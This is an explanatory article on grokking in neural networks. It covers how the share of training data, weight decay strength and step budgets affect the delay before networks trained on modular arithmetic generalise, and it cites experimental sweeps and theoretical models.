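# What speeds or delays grokking: training data fraction, weight decay and label noise

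## What grokking is and how its delay is measured

Grokking is a pattern in which a neural network fits its training data early but reaches high accuracy on unseen data only much later. In between, it does badly on new examples, often for many times as long as the fitting took. Practitioners would normally call such a network overfitted, meaning that it has learned the particular examples instead of the rule behind them, and would not expect further training to help. Power, Burda and colleagues first reported the exception in *Grokking* (January 2022). The word comes from Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, where it means to understand something completely. Their best-known network learned division modulo 97 from half of all possible examples. It came close to perfect accuracy on that half in under 1,000 training steps but needed almost a million to do the same on the rest.

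Whether grokking happens, and how long it is delayed, depends heavily on the amount of training data, weight decay (a steady shrinking of the network's weights) and whether some of the training answers are wrong.

### The task

Most of the experiments use modular addition. The network is given two whole numbers a and b, each between 0 and p − 1 for a fixed number p, and must predict the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 97, for example, 60 + 50 is 110, so the answer is 13. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible pairs, few enough to list in full. Experimenters put a random share of the pairs, the training fraction, into the training set and use the rest as the test set, so test accuracy is measured on every pair the network has not seen.

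The network receives the numbers as bare symbols, so nothing in the input shows that 14 comes after 13. Power and colleagues compare the task to a Sudoku, in which the solver fills the blanks from the entries already there. Very different network weights can fit the given entries. A memorising solution reproduces them but fails on new pairs, while a generalising solution computes the underlying rule. Random guessing is right about 1% of the time, because there are 97 possible answers.

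### What a training step does

A network's behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Even a small network may have several hundred thousand of them. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers, and the gradient of the loss gives the direction and steepness of its rise for each weight. A gradient step moves every weight slightly in the opposite direction, by an amount set by the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a random batch of examples, often with momentum, which carries over part of the previous movement. Many grokking experiments use the whole training set at every step, so a step and an epoch (one pass through the data) are the same. The optimiser Adam also divides each weight's movement by the typical recent size of its gradients, so that weights with large and small gradients move at more similar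 rates.

Weight decay adds a pull towards zero. In the classic form, which Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, set out to restore, the weights θ change at each step by

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_t - \alpha \nabla f_t(\theta_t)$$

where α is the learning rate, ∇f the gradient and λ the strength of the decay. Under plain SGD this amounts to adding a penalty on the sum of the squared weights to the loss. Under Adam it does not, because Adam rescales the penalty's gradient along with everything else, and weights with large gradients then shrink less than they should. Loshchilov and Hutter's AdamW keeps the shrinking separate and applies it to all weights at the same rate. Weight decay is one kind of regularisation, the general name for anything in training that favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

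A value of λ is hard to interpret without knowing the optimiser and the learning rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the now common version of AdamW, in which each step shrinks every weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times λ. With a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 1, a frequent choice in this field, each step takes 0.1% off every weight, and a weight with no gradient would halve in about 700 steps. In the formula above, λ = 1 would wipe out the old weights at every step.

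The weight norm measures the overall size of the weights and equals the square root of the sum of their squares. Some papers instead report the root mean square, which divides that sum by the number of weights before taking the root, making networks of different sizes easier to compare.

### One run

Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, use a baseline that shows grokking from start to finish. They trained on 20% of the table for p = 97, which is 1,882 pairs, and tested on the other 7,527. Their network turns each input number into an embedding, a learned list of 256 values, then adds the two embeddings and passes the sum through two more layers. They trained it for 400,000 steps using SGD with momentum, a learning rate of 0.01 and λ = 0.002.

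Training accuracy reached 100% at step 1,000. Test accuracy stayed around 19.9% for thousands of steps, then rose sharply, passed 99% at step 33,000 and ended at 99.35%. Manir and Rupa tracked the weights under these settings and found that their root-mean-square size fell from 0.372 at the start to 0.0695 at the step where the network generalised.

They describe the 19.9% plateau as near chance, but chance is about 1%. The network adds the two embeddings, so 13 + 40 and 40 + 13 are the same input, and about a fifth of the test pairs appear in the training set in reverse order. A network that had only memorised its training pairs would get those right, which probably explains the gap.

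### The solution on circles

Researchers understand unusually well what a network has learned by the end of such a run. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analyzed a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, that they had trained with AdamW on 30% of the table for p = 113. They found that the network did addition by converting it into rotation around a circle.

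Picture the numbers from 0 to p − 1 spaced evenly round a circle, with a at the angle 2πa/p. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and going past a full turn takes care of the remainder. The same trick works if each number sits k places on from the one before, at the angle 2πka/p. This k is the frequency: how many times one goes round the circle while counting from 0 up to p. For each frequency in use, the embedding contains the cosine and sine of the number's angle. Writing w for 2πk/p, the middle layers combine these by the school formulas

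$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

and the last layer gives every candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)). When p is prime, that score reaches its maximum of 1 only at the correct remainder.

A single frequency is enough in principle, but the right answer barely outscores the closest wrong one. For p = 97 and k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by one scores 0.998. Networks widen this margin by adding up several frequencies, whose cosines all peak at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere. In one of Manir and Rupa's networks, the five strongest frequencies were 6, 12, 21, 37 and 46. With equal weights, the right answer scores 5 and the answer one too high scores about 0.13. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular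 Addition in Neural Networks*, proved that a number of frequencies growing only with the logarithm of p is enough for a clear margin. The number of frequencies in their trained networks follows that curve closely.

The best evidence that networks work this way comes from deleting frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found five key frequencies in their transformer (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Deleting those reduced performance to chance, while deleting the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. Which frequencies a network ends up with is partly luck. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that which frequency comes to dominate a neuron depends on that frequency's size and alignment at random initialization, and that weight decay later removes the others.

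*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes networks that average the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. McCracken and colleagues regard this as another version of the same scheme. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) gives a formula for weights that let a simple two-layer network solve the task with 100% accuracy. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, however, Ootani (2026) found no circles in the embeddings of a transformer with only 11,856 weights, although it could generalise.

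Nanda and colleagues also found that the rotation-based circuit formed gradually while test accuracy was still poor. Accuracy jumped only later, as weight decay removed the memorised answers. The sudden rise in accuracy is therefore a poor guide to when the network began to learn the rule.

### Measuring the delay

Manir and Rupa record the first step at which training accuracy reaches 99%, T<sub>train</sub>, and the first at which test accuracy does, T<sub>grok</sub>. The grokking delay is the difference:

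$$\Delta T = T_{\text{grok}} - T_{\text{train}}$$

In the baseline run it is 33,000 − 1,000 = 32,000 steps.

Papers often conflate the delay with whether the network generalises at all and with how many steps it needs to do so from the start of training. Each of these can change without the others. Suppose a change to the training made the baseline network memorise at step 20,000 instead of step 1,000 and affected nothing else. The delay would drop to 13,000 steps, but the network would not learn the rule any sooner. A network can also generalise with no delay. Of 190 runs with p = 199 in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), 157 had a delay of zero, 30 had a positive delay and 3 remained unresolved when training stopped at 5,000 epochs. Describing the 157 runs as "no grokking" would be correct but very misleading, because those networks did generalise.

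The accuracy thresholds also differ. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, requires 99% on the training data but only 95% on the test data, and Ootani counts a run as a success at 70%. Checking accuracy only at intervals makes the timing less precise still. Elsewhere in their paper, Manir and Rupa list the baseline seed at 2,000 and 34,000 steps, which is consistent with checking every 2,000 steps, though the delay is the same.

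A network can cross the accuracy threshold and later fall back. In *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026) kept training after the first crossing. All 25 of their two-layer baseline networks passed 95% test accuracy, 22 later fell back to that level or below at least once, and 23 were above it at the end. Other properties can take longer to settle than accuracy does. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) reports complexity measures that were three to five times their final value at the moment of grokking.

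### Step budgets and random seeds

A run that has not generalised by the time training stops counts as a failure. Power and colleagues gave most of their runs 100,000 steps, but allowed 500,000 when measuring learning times and a million for the division run. The division run, the most famous example of grokking, showed very little sign of generalising before step 100,000, so it would have counted as a failure under their usual budget. In the same paper, no network learned x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 within the budget, even when trained on 95% of the table. It is not known whether more steps would have helped.

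Runs that fail to generalise before training ends also distort the average delay. Hampton and colleagues trained 25 one-layer baseline networks for 50,000 epochs, and 8 of them generalised, after 37,350 epochs on average. Counting the other 17 as 50,000 raises the average to 45,952, which still underestimates the true mean because none of the 17 had generalised by then. Of Kataria's 356 completed runs, 297 generalised within 150,000 steps, with delays from 100 steps to more than 100,000. The main analysis covers only these 297. As a check, Kataria fitted a survival model of the kind medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. It includes the remaining 59 runs by treating each as "longer than 150,000 steps".

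Manir and Rupa leave failed runs out of their mean delays but report how many there were. The count matters because stopping an experiment earlier can turn slow successes into failures and lower the mean. At their baseline settings, five seeds (runs that differ only in their random starting point) gave delays of 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps and one failure. The mean of the four successes is 72,000 steps. Had the experiment stopped at 200,000 steps, the slowest success would have become a second failure and the mean would have fallen to 26,000, making grokking look almost three times as fast. The median over all five seeds, counting failures as the slowest runs, is 32,000 in both cases.

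Some set-ups are less erratic. Kataria repeated ten configurations with five seeds each and found a typical spread of 8% of the mean, rising to 18% where grokking was close to failing. Kataria's networks trained on at least 30% of the table, while Manir and Rupa's trained on 20%. The smaller fraction may have put Manir and Rupa's networks closer to failing to grok.

Near the boundary between success and failure, a single run is weak evidence. Ootani changed only the number of processor threads, which alters the order in which the computer adds numbers and so how it rounds the last digits. This turned success into failure or the reverse for 49 of 300 seeds, though the total number of successes only rose from 74 to 81. Three effects that Ootani had first seen in single runs, including a graphics processor that seemed to suppress grokking, disappeared in paired comparisons across many seeds.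 Networks in these experiments generalised soon after memorising, so the results are better evidence about whether a network generalises than about how long the delay lasts. Ootani estimates that two success rates, each based on ten seeds, need to differby about 30 percentage points before the difference means much. Many grokking experiments use three seeds per setting, and a setting that works only half the time will still succeed on all three seeds in one case out of eight.

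## The training data fraction: how less data lengthens the delay, and when there is too little

A network that trains on a smaller share of the table takes longer to learn the rule, and if the share is too small, training stops before the network learns it. The time it needs to memorise the training examples hardly changes, so nearly all the extra time adds to the grokking delay.

### The original measurements

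Power and colleagues made their most detailed measurements on permutations instead of modular addition. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing two rearrangements in a row always gives one of the same 120, so the full table of pairs has 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. They trained a small transformer on different fractions of this table, with seven seeds for each fraction, and recorded the median number of steps until test accuracy first reached 99%.

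Final accuracy stayed at 100% over a range of training fractions, although less data usually worsens the final result. Only the training time changed. When the training set was around 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point (144 entries) raised the median time by 40–50%. These increases compound, so removing five points multiplies the time by between 1.4<sup>5</sup> ≈ 5.4 and 1.5<sup>5</sup> ≈ 7.6. A network that needed 50,000 steps at 30% would need roughly 270,000 to 380,000 at 25%.

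The time to reach 99% accuracy on the training data fell slightly as the training set shrank, presumably because there was less to memorise. With plenty of data, the training and test curves rose almost together, and the delay disappeared because the networks learned the rule about as fast as they fitted the examples.

Power and colleagues call the growth exponential and saw it on every task that their networks could learn. If the growth is exponential, there is no minimum training fraction, because the time becomes very long but stays finite at any fraction. A curve that goes to infinity at some minimum fraction would look much the same over a range as narrow as 25–30%, so these measurements are not enough to distinguish the two.

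### Some rules need more data than others

The same paper compares a dozen operations, with three seeds for each operation and training fraction. Modular division has the same table as modular subtraction with a modulus one smaller, apart from the names of the symbols. The names make no difference to a network trained only on abstract symbols, and the two operations did need about the same amount of data.

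Symmetric operations, where swapping a and b leaves the answer unchanged, needed less data than similar operations without that property. For example, addition needed less than subtraction. Power and colleagues suspect that this depends partly on the type of network, since a transformer can learn a symmetric rule by ignoring the order of its inputs. If the training set is a random 30% of the addition table, the chance that it contains at least one of a + b and b + a is 1 − 0.7² = 51%, so a network that ignores order has the answers to about half the table.

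The networks also learned an operation that combines two formulas, dividing when b is odd and subtracting when b is even. With the cubic expression, however, they memorised the training entries but learned no pattern that applied to the rest, at every training fraction up to 95%. More data is therefore not always enough, at least within 100,000 steps.

Ootani found that the number of possible answers affects how much training data is needed more than the form of the rule does. The task was to compute expressions such as ab + cd from four digits and give the remainder after division by M, so there are 10,000 possible inputs whatever M is. With M = 7, all three networks trained on 10% of the inputs generalised, and none of the three trained on 5% did. With M = 10, 4 out of 10 networks generalised at 20% and all 10 did at 30%. Replacing ab + cd with (a + b)(c + d) made little difference, with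 3 out of 10 generalising at 20% and 9 out of 10 at 30%.

The pattern has exceptions. On a smaller, three-digit task with 30% of the inputs used for training, all ten networks succeeded with M = 6 and none with M = 5. Ootani's explanation is that 5 divides evenly into the ten digits, which gives the inputs extra structure.

A shortage of data can look like a limit on what a network can learn. Ootani's small transformer failed on ab + cd with M = 10 in all ten runs when it trained on about 8% of the inputs, but the same network learned the task almost perfectly from 40%. Splitting the task into simpler operations also worked, without any more data. Two specialised networks, working one after the other, succeeded in all ten runs on an amount of data with which a single network always failed. They did so largely by memorising small tables. A pair of digits has only 100 possible values, so a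 modest number of examples covers most of them. Splitting the task therefore gets round the shortage of data, but it isn't evidence that the networks found the rule sooner.

### Later sweeps

Nanda and colleagues varied the training fraction for modular addition with p = 113 and p = 401. All the runs below used the same weight decay.

| Training fraction | Pairs, p = 113 | Result | Pairs, p = 401 | Result |
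|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | – | not tested | 8,040 | no generalisation |
| 10% | 1,277 | no generalisation | 16,080 | no generalisation |
| 20% | 2,554 | no generalisation | 32,160 | no delay |
| 30% | 3,831 | delay | 48,240 | no delay |
| 40–50% | 5,108–6,385 | shorter delay | – | not tested |
| 60% or more | 7,661 or more | no delay | – | not tested |

With p = 113, the networks memorised at about the same speed at every fraction, as in the original experiments. All of those that generalised used the rotation method, so with more data they found the same kind of solution sooner. The delay also depended on limited data in other tasks. When Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer to add five-digit numbers, it showed no delay if it received new random examples at every step, but it showed one if it was restricted to 700 examples.

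The failures at 10% and 20% are weaker evidence for a minimum training fraction than they seem. These runs lasted 40,000 epochs, and the networks trained on 30% of the data needed about 10,000. If each percentage point of data removed increased training time by 40%, as in the permutation experiment, a network trained on 20% would need about 29 times as long, or 290,000 epochs. It would therefore fail within 40,000 epochs even if it could eventually learn the rule.

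The minimum also depends on the set-up. Manir and Rupa chose 20% because with larger fractions their network generalised without the delay, whereas Nanda and colleagues' transformer did not generalise at 20%. Manir and Rupa's simpler network treats a + b and b + a as the same input, which raises its effective coverage from 20% to 36% and probably explains part of the difference. The two experiments also used different optimisers and training lengths. Stronger weight decay lowers the minimum too.

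Other sweeps show the same general pattern. In *Exploring Grokking* (2024), a network trained on 30% of a table for p = 97 fitted its training data after about 200 steps and reached 100% accuracy on the test data after 9,100. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) reports that the time to generalise on modular addition fell from 3,500 steps to 500 as the training set grew past the minimum. The time to memorise barely changed, and by the end the two times were about equal. *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026) found that, with p = 197, both a transformer and a simpler network memorised quickly and generalised after a delay that depended on the training fraction.

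The steepness varies much more. In *ILDR* (2026), a paper on detecting grokking early, the networks generalised at step 15,800 with a training fraction of 20%, at 3,800 with 30%, at 3,000 with 40% and at 3,100 with 50%. Cutting the fraction from 30% to 20% roughly quadrupled the time, an average compounded increase of about 15% per percentage point, while going from 40% to 50% made almost no difference.

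Kataria found a gentler slope. Across the runs that generalised, with training fractions of 30%, 50%, 70% and 97%, the number of steps needed to generalise followed

$$T \propto D^{-2.04}$$

where D is the training fraction. Doubling the data cut the time by a factor of about 4.1, and the exponent was similar for addition (−1.95) and division (−2.12). On this curve, going from 28% to 27% of the table would add about 8% to the time, compared with the 40–50% that Power and colleagues measured. Their result corresponds to a local exponent of roughly −10.

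The two results are compatible if the delay grows more steeply as the training fraction approaches the minimum needed to generalise. Kataria's lowest fraction was 30%, and the fit leaves out the runs that had not generalised when training stopped, which would have been among the slowest. A power law summarises the delay reasonably well when data is ample, but it cannot represent a minimum because it gives a finite time for any amount of data above zero.

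*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* measured how fast the periodic structure in the network grows once it has begun to take off. Across training fractions of 30%, 50% and 70%, the growth rate rose roughly as the fraction to the power 4.28, so doubling the data would make growth about 19 times faster. The paper presents this as a description, not as evidence for a particular cause. Still, the result suggests that more data makes the general solution form faster once it has started, in addition to any effect on how soon it starts.

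Later work has also found the steep rise near a minimum, but has not properly tested its size. The sweeps by Nanda and colleagues, by Kataria and in *ILDR* all use steps of at least five percentage points, which are too coarse to check the figure of 40–50% per point.

### When more data slows learning

Beyond the minimum, more data usually speeds up generalisation until adding more makes little difference, but it can also slow it down. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, So, Lee and No (2026) trained small transformers to take two five-letter strings of A, C, G and T and write out the 6 × 6 table of scores that biologists use to align such sequences. An answer counted as correct only if every entry was right. The networks reached high test accuracy in the fewest steps with a medium-sized training set. With the largest sets, both training and test accuracy took longer to rise.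 On three-digit multiplication, more data shortened the time to generalise until it levelled off, with no comparable slowdown.

So and colleagues looked for the cause in a simpler system, a row of cells, each either 0 or 1. Under Rule 90, one of the rules they studied, a cell becomes 1 if its two neighbours differ and 0 if they match. Over all possible inputs, neither neighbour alone predicts the result. In a small random sample, however, one value will by chance occur more often than the other, or one neighbour will predict the result slightly better than guessing. These accidental patterns fade as the sample grows. When they added such patterns to the training data, the networks generalised faster, even on test data that had none. When they balanced the data to remove the patterns from individual cells, the networks took longer to fit it.

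This is good evidence for the mechanism in Rule 90. It is less certain that the same mechanism explains the slowdown on the alignment task, because having more individual examples to fit may also play a part there. Nothing similar has shown up in the modular addition sweeps. The difference in *ILDR* between 3,000 steps at 40% and 3,100 at 50% is far too small to count.

### Too few examples to fix the structure

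*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) explains the minimum by how much the training examples reveal about the embeddings. Its model network learns ordinary addition, without taking remainders. The network looks up an embedding for each of the two numbers, adds the embeddings and passes the sum to a decoder, which produces an answer.

Suppose the training set contains 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Both answers are 5. If the decoder never gives the same output for two different inputs, the network can get both right only if

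$$E_1 + E_4 = E_2 + E_3$$

where E<sub>1</sub> is the embedding of 1, and so on. The two examples tie the four embeddings together. Rearranging the equation shows that the step from 1 to 2 must equal the step from 3 to 4.

The numbers from 0 to 5 give 21 different sums if a + b and b + a count as one. If the training set contains 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, 0 + 4 and 1 + 3, and 1 + 5 and 2 + 4, these three pairs put the embeddings in two evenly spaced groups, 0-1-2 and 3-4-5, with the same step size in both. They don't determine the size of the gap between 2 and 3.

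The network will already get 0 + 5 right without having seen it, because E<sub>0</sub> + E<sub>5</sub> equals E<sub>2</sub> + E<sub>3</sub> whatever the gap. It has no such basis for 3 + 3, because E<sub>3</sub> + E<sub>3</sub> equals E<sub>2</sub> + E<sub>4</sub> only if the gap is the same size as the other steps. Adding 2 + 2 to the training set forces the gap to match, because 2 + 2 has the same answer as 1 + 3. The network then gets 3 + 3 right too, even though the added example has the answer 4 rather than 6.

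A random training set has some probability of containing ties that determine every step. For the numbers 0 to 9, Liu and colleagues calculated that this probability rises sharply at a training fraction of about 40%. The networks they trained showed a sudden change at about the same fraction.

The theory also gives a time. Liu and colleagues replace the real loss with a simpler one, the average amount by which the embeddings violate the ties. Gradient descent on this loss corrects each independent irregularity in the spacing at its own exponential rate. The slowest rate, r, determines how long the whole process takes:

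$$\text{steps} \sim \frac{1}{\alpha r}$$

where α is the learning rate of the embeddings. If the training set leaves a gap open, r is zero and the structure never forms. Just above the minimum r is small, and on average it grows as the data increase. The theory therefore predicts both the threshold and the slowdown near it, although Liu and colleagues found only qualitative agreement with the times of real networks.

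The theory's main weakness is its assumption that the decoder never gives the same answer for two different sums of embeddings. A network that has memorised 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 separately violates this assumption, because it answers 5 to both even though the embeddings have different sums. The theory describes the structure the data would impose on a network that could not memorise in this way. To explain why real networks memorise first, Liu and colleagues add a second idea, that the decoder learns too fast relative to the embeddings.

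The strict argument also fails for modular addition. Equal steps along a line would have to lead from p − 1 back to 0, which is possible only if every step is zero and all the numbers share one embedding. Networks avoid this by placing the numbers on a circle, but pairs with the same answer then no longer have the same sum of embeddings, so the decoder must map many different sums to one answer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some decoders would need a broader definition of a tie. They saw the embeddings of a transformer form a circle as it reached perfect test accuracy with p = 53, which supports the general idea but not the 40% figure.

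### Slow learning near a threshold

Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2024), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, found a similar slowdown in a much simpler system that they could solve exactly. Each input is a list of random numbers, and the correct output is a weighted sum of them. A model with one weight per number is trained to match this output by gradient descent on the squared error. A prediction counts as correct if its error is below a small threshold.

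Let q be the number of weights divided by the number of training examples. When q is below 1, the learner always finds the right weights eventually, and the delay between high training accuracy and high test accuracy is approximately

$$\Delta t \approx \frac{-\ln(1-\sqrt{q})}{2\alpha\,(1-\sqrt{q})^2}$$

where α is again the learning rate. The bottom of the fraction approaches zero as q approaches 1, so the delay becomes infinite. For 1,000 weights and a learning rate of 0.01, which Levi and colleagues used in their experiments, the formula gives these delays:

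| Training examples | q | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 41 |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 720 |
| 1,111 | 0.9 | 56,000 |
| 1,010 | 0.99 | 10.5 million |

Removing the last 101 examples makes the delay almost 190 times as long, because the remaining examples barely constrain some combinations of the weights. Errors in those combinations have little effect on the training loss, so gradient descent corrects them very slowly, but they affect predictions on new inputs as much as any other errors do. With fewer than 1,000 examples, the data don't constrain some combinations at all, so gradient descent never corrects the errors in them. With 800 examples, a fifth of the original test error remains permanently.

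This model exactly predicts both a data threshold and a slowdown, but only for a linear learner with random inputs. The training and test losses both fall smoothly, with no switch from memorising to understanding, and the test loss crosses the accuracy threshold later than the training loss. Levi and colleagues conclude that a late jump in accuracy can result from how accuracy is measured. That cannot fully explain grokking in modular addition, where the network replaces one way of computing answers with another.

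Counting weights does not predict whether a network will generalise on modular addition either. Kataria's networks had between 100,000 and 960,000 weights and fewer than 12,400 training examples, so q was far above 1, yet most of them generalised. If the same mechanism applies, something other than the total number of weights must set the threshold.

*Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) claims more generally that grokking occurs near critical points, where training is slow and the kind of solution it reaches changes. It interprets the results of Power and colleagues this way, with perfect generalisation above a critical training fraction and none below. This fits the steepening of the curve, but an exponential curve also fits the original measurements.

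Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, offer a reason why less data slows learning that doesn't depend on a threshold. They split the early gradient of a two-layer network into two parts. One is the gradient the network would have with the complete table, which builds up the periodic structure, and the other is the error from seeing only a sample. With correct labels, their upper bound on the variance of this error is proportional to (1 − ρ)/ρ, where ρ is the training fraction. This ratio is 0.25 at 80%, 1 at 50% and 4 at 20%, so less data allows much more noise in the gradient that leads the network to the rule. The result applies only near the start of training from small weights, and it doesn't give a minimum training fraction or a time for learning the rule.

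### How the minimum changes with p

*Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies how the amount of data needed for modular addition grows with the modulus p. Early in training, the weights of a typical network move so little that the network behaves like a kernel method, which predicts the answer for a new pair from its similarity to the training pairs. The measure of similarity does not depend on the training data.

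This is a poor way to learn modular addition from bare symbols, because the learner would treat the table the same way if someone shuffled all the names. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that if any kernel method with this property trains on less than a constant fraction of all p² pairs, its average squared error on the whole table is at least half that of a predictor that always outputs zero. They also proved that a wide enough network can fit all its training examples while still behaving this way. Together, the two results explain why networks memorise first and do badly on new pairs. The explanation has a gap, because a large squared error does not guarantee wrong answers. A network can choose the right answer even when its scores are far from their targets.

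Later the network begins to change its own measure of similarity, and much less data can then be enough. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that, for solutions of a certain kind, the share of wrong answers is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p^{5/3}}{n}}$$

where n is the number of training pairs, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The network therefore needs somewhat more than p<sup>5/3</sup> pairs. As a share of the table this is p<sup>−1/3</sup>, which shrinks slowly as p grows.

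The proof covers two-layer networks that square the signal in their middle layer, whose width must be at least 8p and grow at most in proportion to p. The solution must fit every training example and beat the wrong answers by a clear margin relative to its largest weight. Mohamadi and colleagues encourage this with a tiny penalty on the largest weight, which stands in for the effect of Adam. They observed in experiments that training finds such solutions. The theorem gives an amount of data that is enough, but not the number of training steps needed, so it addresses the threshold without explaining the slowdown.

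The experiments support this account of the delay. The similarity measure changed far more after the networks had fitted the training data than before. Starting from very small weights made the measure change earlier and closed the gap between training and test accuracy, but slowed training overall.

*Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) proves that the number of examples must grow at least in proportion to p. Some such limit makes sense, because a network cannot learn about a symbol that is missing from its training data. The true requirement could lie anywhere between p and p<sup>5/3</sup>.

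Nanda and colleagues' results allow a rough check. With p = 113, the minimum under their settings was between 20% and 30% of the table. If the necessary share shrinks as p<sup>−1/3</sup>, it should be between 13% and 20% for p = 401. This fits their results, since their networks failed at 10% and succeeded at 20%. If the number of pairs needed grew in proportion to p instead, between 9,100 and 13,600 would have been enough for p = 401, but the networks failed with 16,080. The check covers only two values of p, with three networks for each of the smaller fractions at p = 401, and the proof concerns a different kind of network from these transformers.

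The theory does not fully explain these results. The delay vanished at somewhere above 50% of the table for p = 113 but at no more than 20% for p = 401. A kernel method needs a constant share, so the early, kernel-like stage cannot account for such a large drop. The likely reason is that 32,160 pairs are much harder to memorise than 7,661, which gives the network time to form the rule before it finishes memorising. Nanda and colleagues give a related explanation, that so much data favours the generalising solution from the start. Whether a network shows a delay therefore depends on the absolute number of examples as well as their share of the table.

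## The strength of weight decay: how the delay changes and where grokking stops

Stronger weight decay also shortens the delay and lets a network learn the rule from less data. Both effects hold only up to a point, because if weight decay is too strong, the network cannot fit its training examples.

### The first comparison

Power and colleagues compared weight decay with other changes to training on a single task. They tried computing each step from the whole training set, raising or lowering the learning rate, adding random noise to the steps or the weights, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. For each change, they recorded accuracy at different training fractions, with three seeds per fraction. Networks trained with AdamW and a weight decay of λ = 1 needed less than half as much data as those trained with most of the other changes.

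Power and colleagues also tried pulling the weights towards their random starting values instead of towards zero, which helped, but not as much. They concluded that near-zero weights suit these tasks, but that this explains only part of weight decay's benefit. The comparison doesn't separate the causes cleanly, since the starting weights are small and a pull towards them also stops the weights from growing.

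All these runs had a fixed step budget, so the result doesn't show whether weight decay reduces the data a network needs in principle or speeds up learning enough for it to finish within that budget.

### Two sweeps

Two experiments from 2026 varied λ on addition with p = 97. Manir and Rupa trained four-layer networks on 20% of the table, using SGD with momentum and a learning rate of 0.03. They used three seeds per value of λ and allowed up to 400,000 steps. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, trained one-layer transformers on 50% of the table, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and ten seeds per value.

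| Experiment | λ | Generalised | Mean steps | Outcome of the failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manir and Rupa, SGD | 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | – | memorised only |
| | 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 | memorised only |
| | 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 | – |
| | 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 | – |
| | 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 | – |
| | 0.002 | 0 of 3 | – | did not memorise |
| | 0.005 | 0 of 3 | – | did not memorise |
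| Truong and colleagues, AdamW | 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – | memorised only |
| | 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – | memorised only |
| | 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | – |
| | 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | – |
| | 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | – |
| | 1 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | – |
| | 2 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 | did not generalise |
| | 5 | 0 of 10 | – | did not memorise |

The SGD figures give the delay after memorising, but the AdamW figures give the time from the start of training, which includes roughly 800 steps of memorising at λ = 1.

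Both sweeps have the same three regimes. With weak decay, the networks memorise but do not generalise before training stops. With moderate decay, they all generalise, and sooner as λ rises. With strong decay, they fail to memorise. But the boundaries between regimes lie at very different values of λ. Manir and Rupa's networks could not memorise at 0.002, while Truong and colleagues' networks had too little decay at 0.01 to generalise before training stopped.

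### Weak decay: not enough time

The failures at the weak end are little evidence of whether these networks would ever generalise. Across the three middle values in Manir and Rupa's sweep, the delay multiplied by λ is nearly constant, at 22, 22.7 and 25.3. If this continued to smaller values, the delay would be about 440,000 steps at λ = 0.00005 and 2.2 million at 0.00001. Both exceed the budget of 400,000 steps, so we would expect few or no successes at the first value and none at the second, which is what happened.

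Truong and colleagues stopped their runs at λ = 0.001 and 0.01 after 15,000 steps, barely longer than networks with λ = 0.1 needed to generalise. The time to generalise rose sixfold when λ fell from 1 to 0.1. If it rose sixfold again, networks with λ = 0.01 would need about 76,000 steps.

Their explanation is that weak decay leaves no difference in weight norm between the memorising and the generalising solution. At λ = 0.01 the squared norm was about 14,700 when the networks had memorised and 11,900 at the end. But none of these networks had generalised, so the second figure is only the norm when training stopped. Decay alone would have reduced the squared norm by about a quarter in 15,000 steps, and the actual reduction was about a fifth. The weights were therefore shrinking at close to the expected rate but still had much further to shrink.

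*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) supports this reading with a much finer grid of learning rates and weight decays, on addition modulo 23. For λ between 0.00002 and 0.0007, the edge between memorising and grokking runs diagonally across the grid, and halving λ moves it to a learning rate about 2.2 times as high. A formula that assumes that networks fail to grok only because they run out of time predicts a factor of about 1.9. At this end of the range, whether a network groks therefore depends roughly on the learning rate times λ, which determines how much the weights can shrink during the run.

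Setting λ to zero does not always prevent grokking either, as *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports for modular addition and subtraction.

### Moderate decay: how much faster?

Increasing weight decay tenfold made generalisation 8.7 times faster in the SGD sweep and 6 times faster in the AdamW sweep. Exact inverse proportion would make it 10 times faster, and Truong and colleagues derive a formula for the delay that explains part of the difference.

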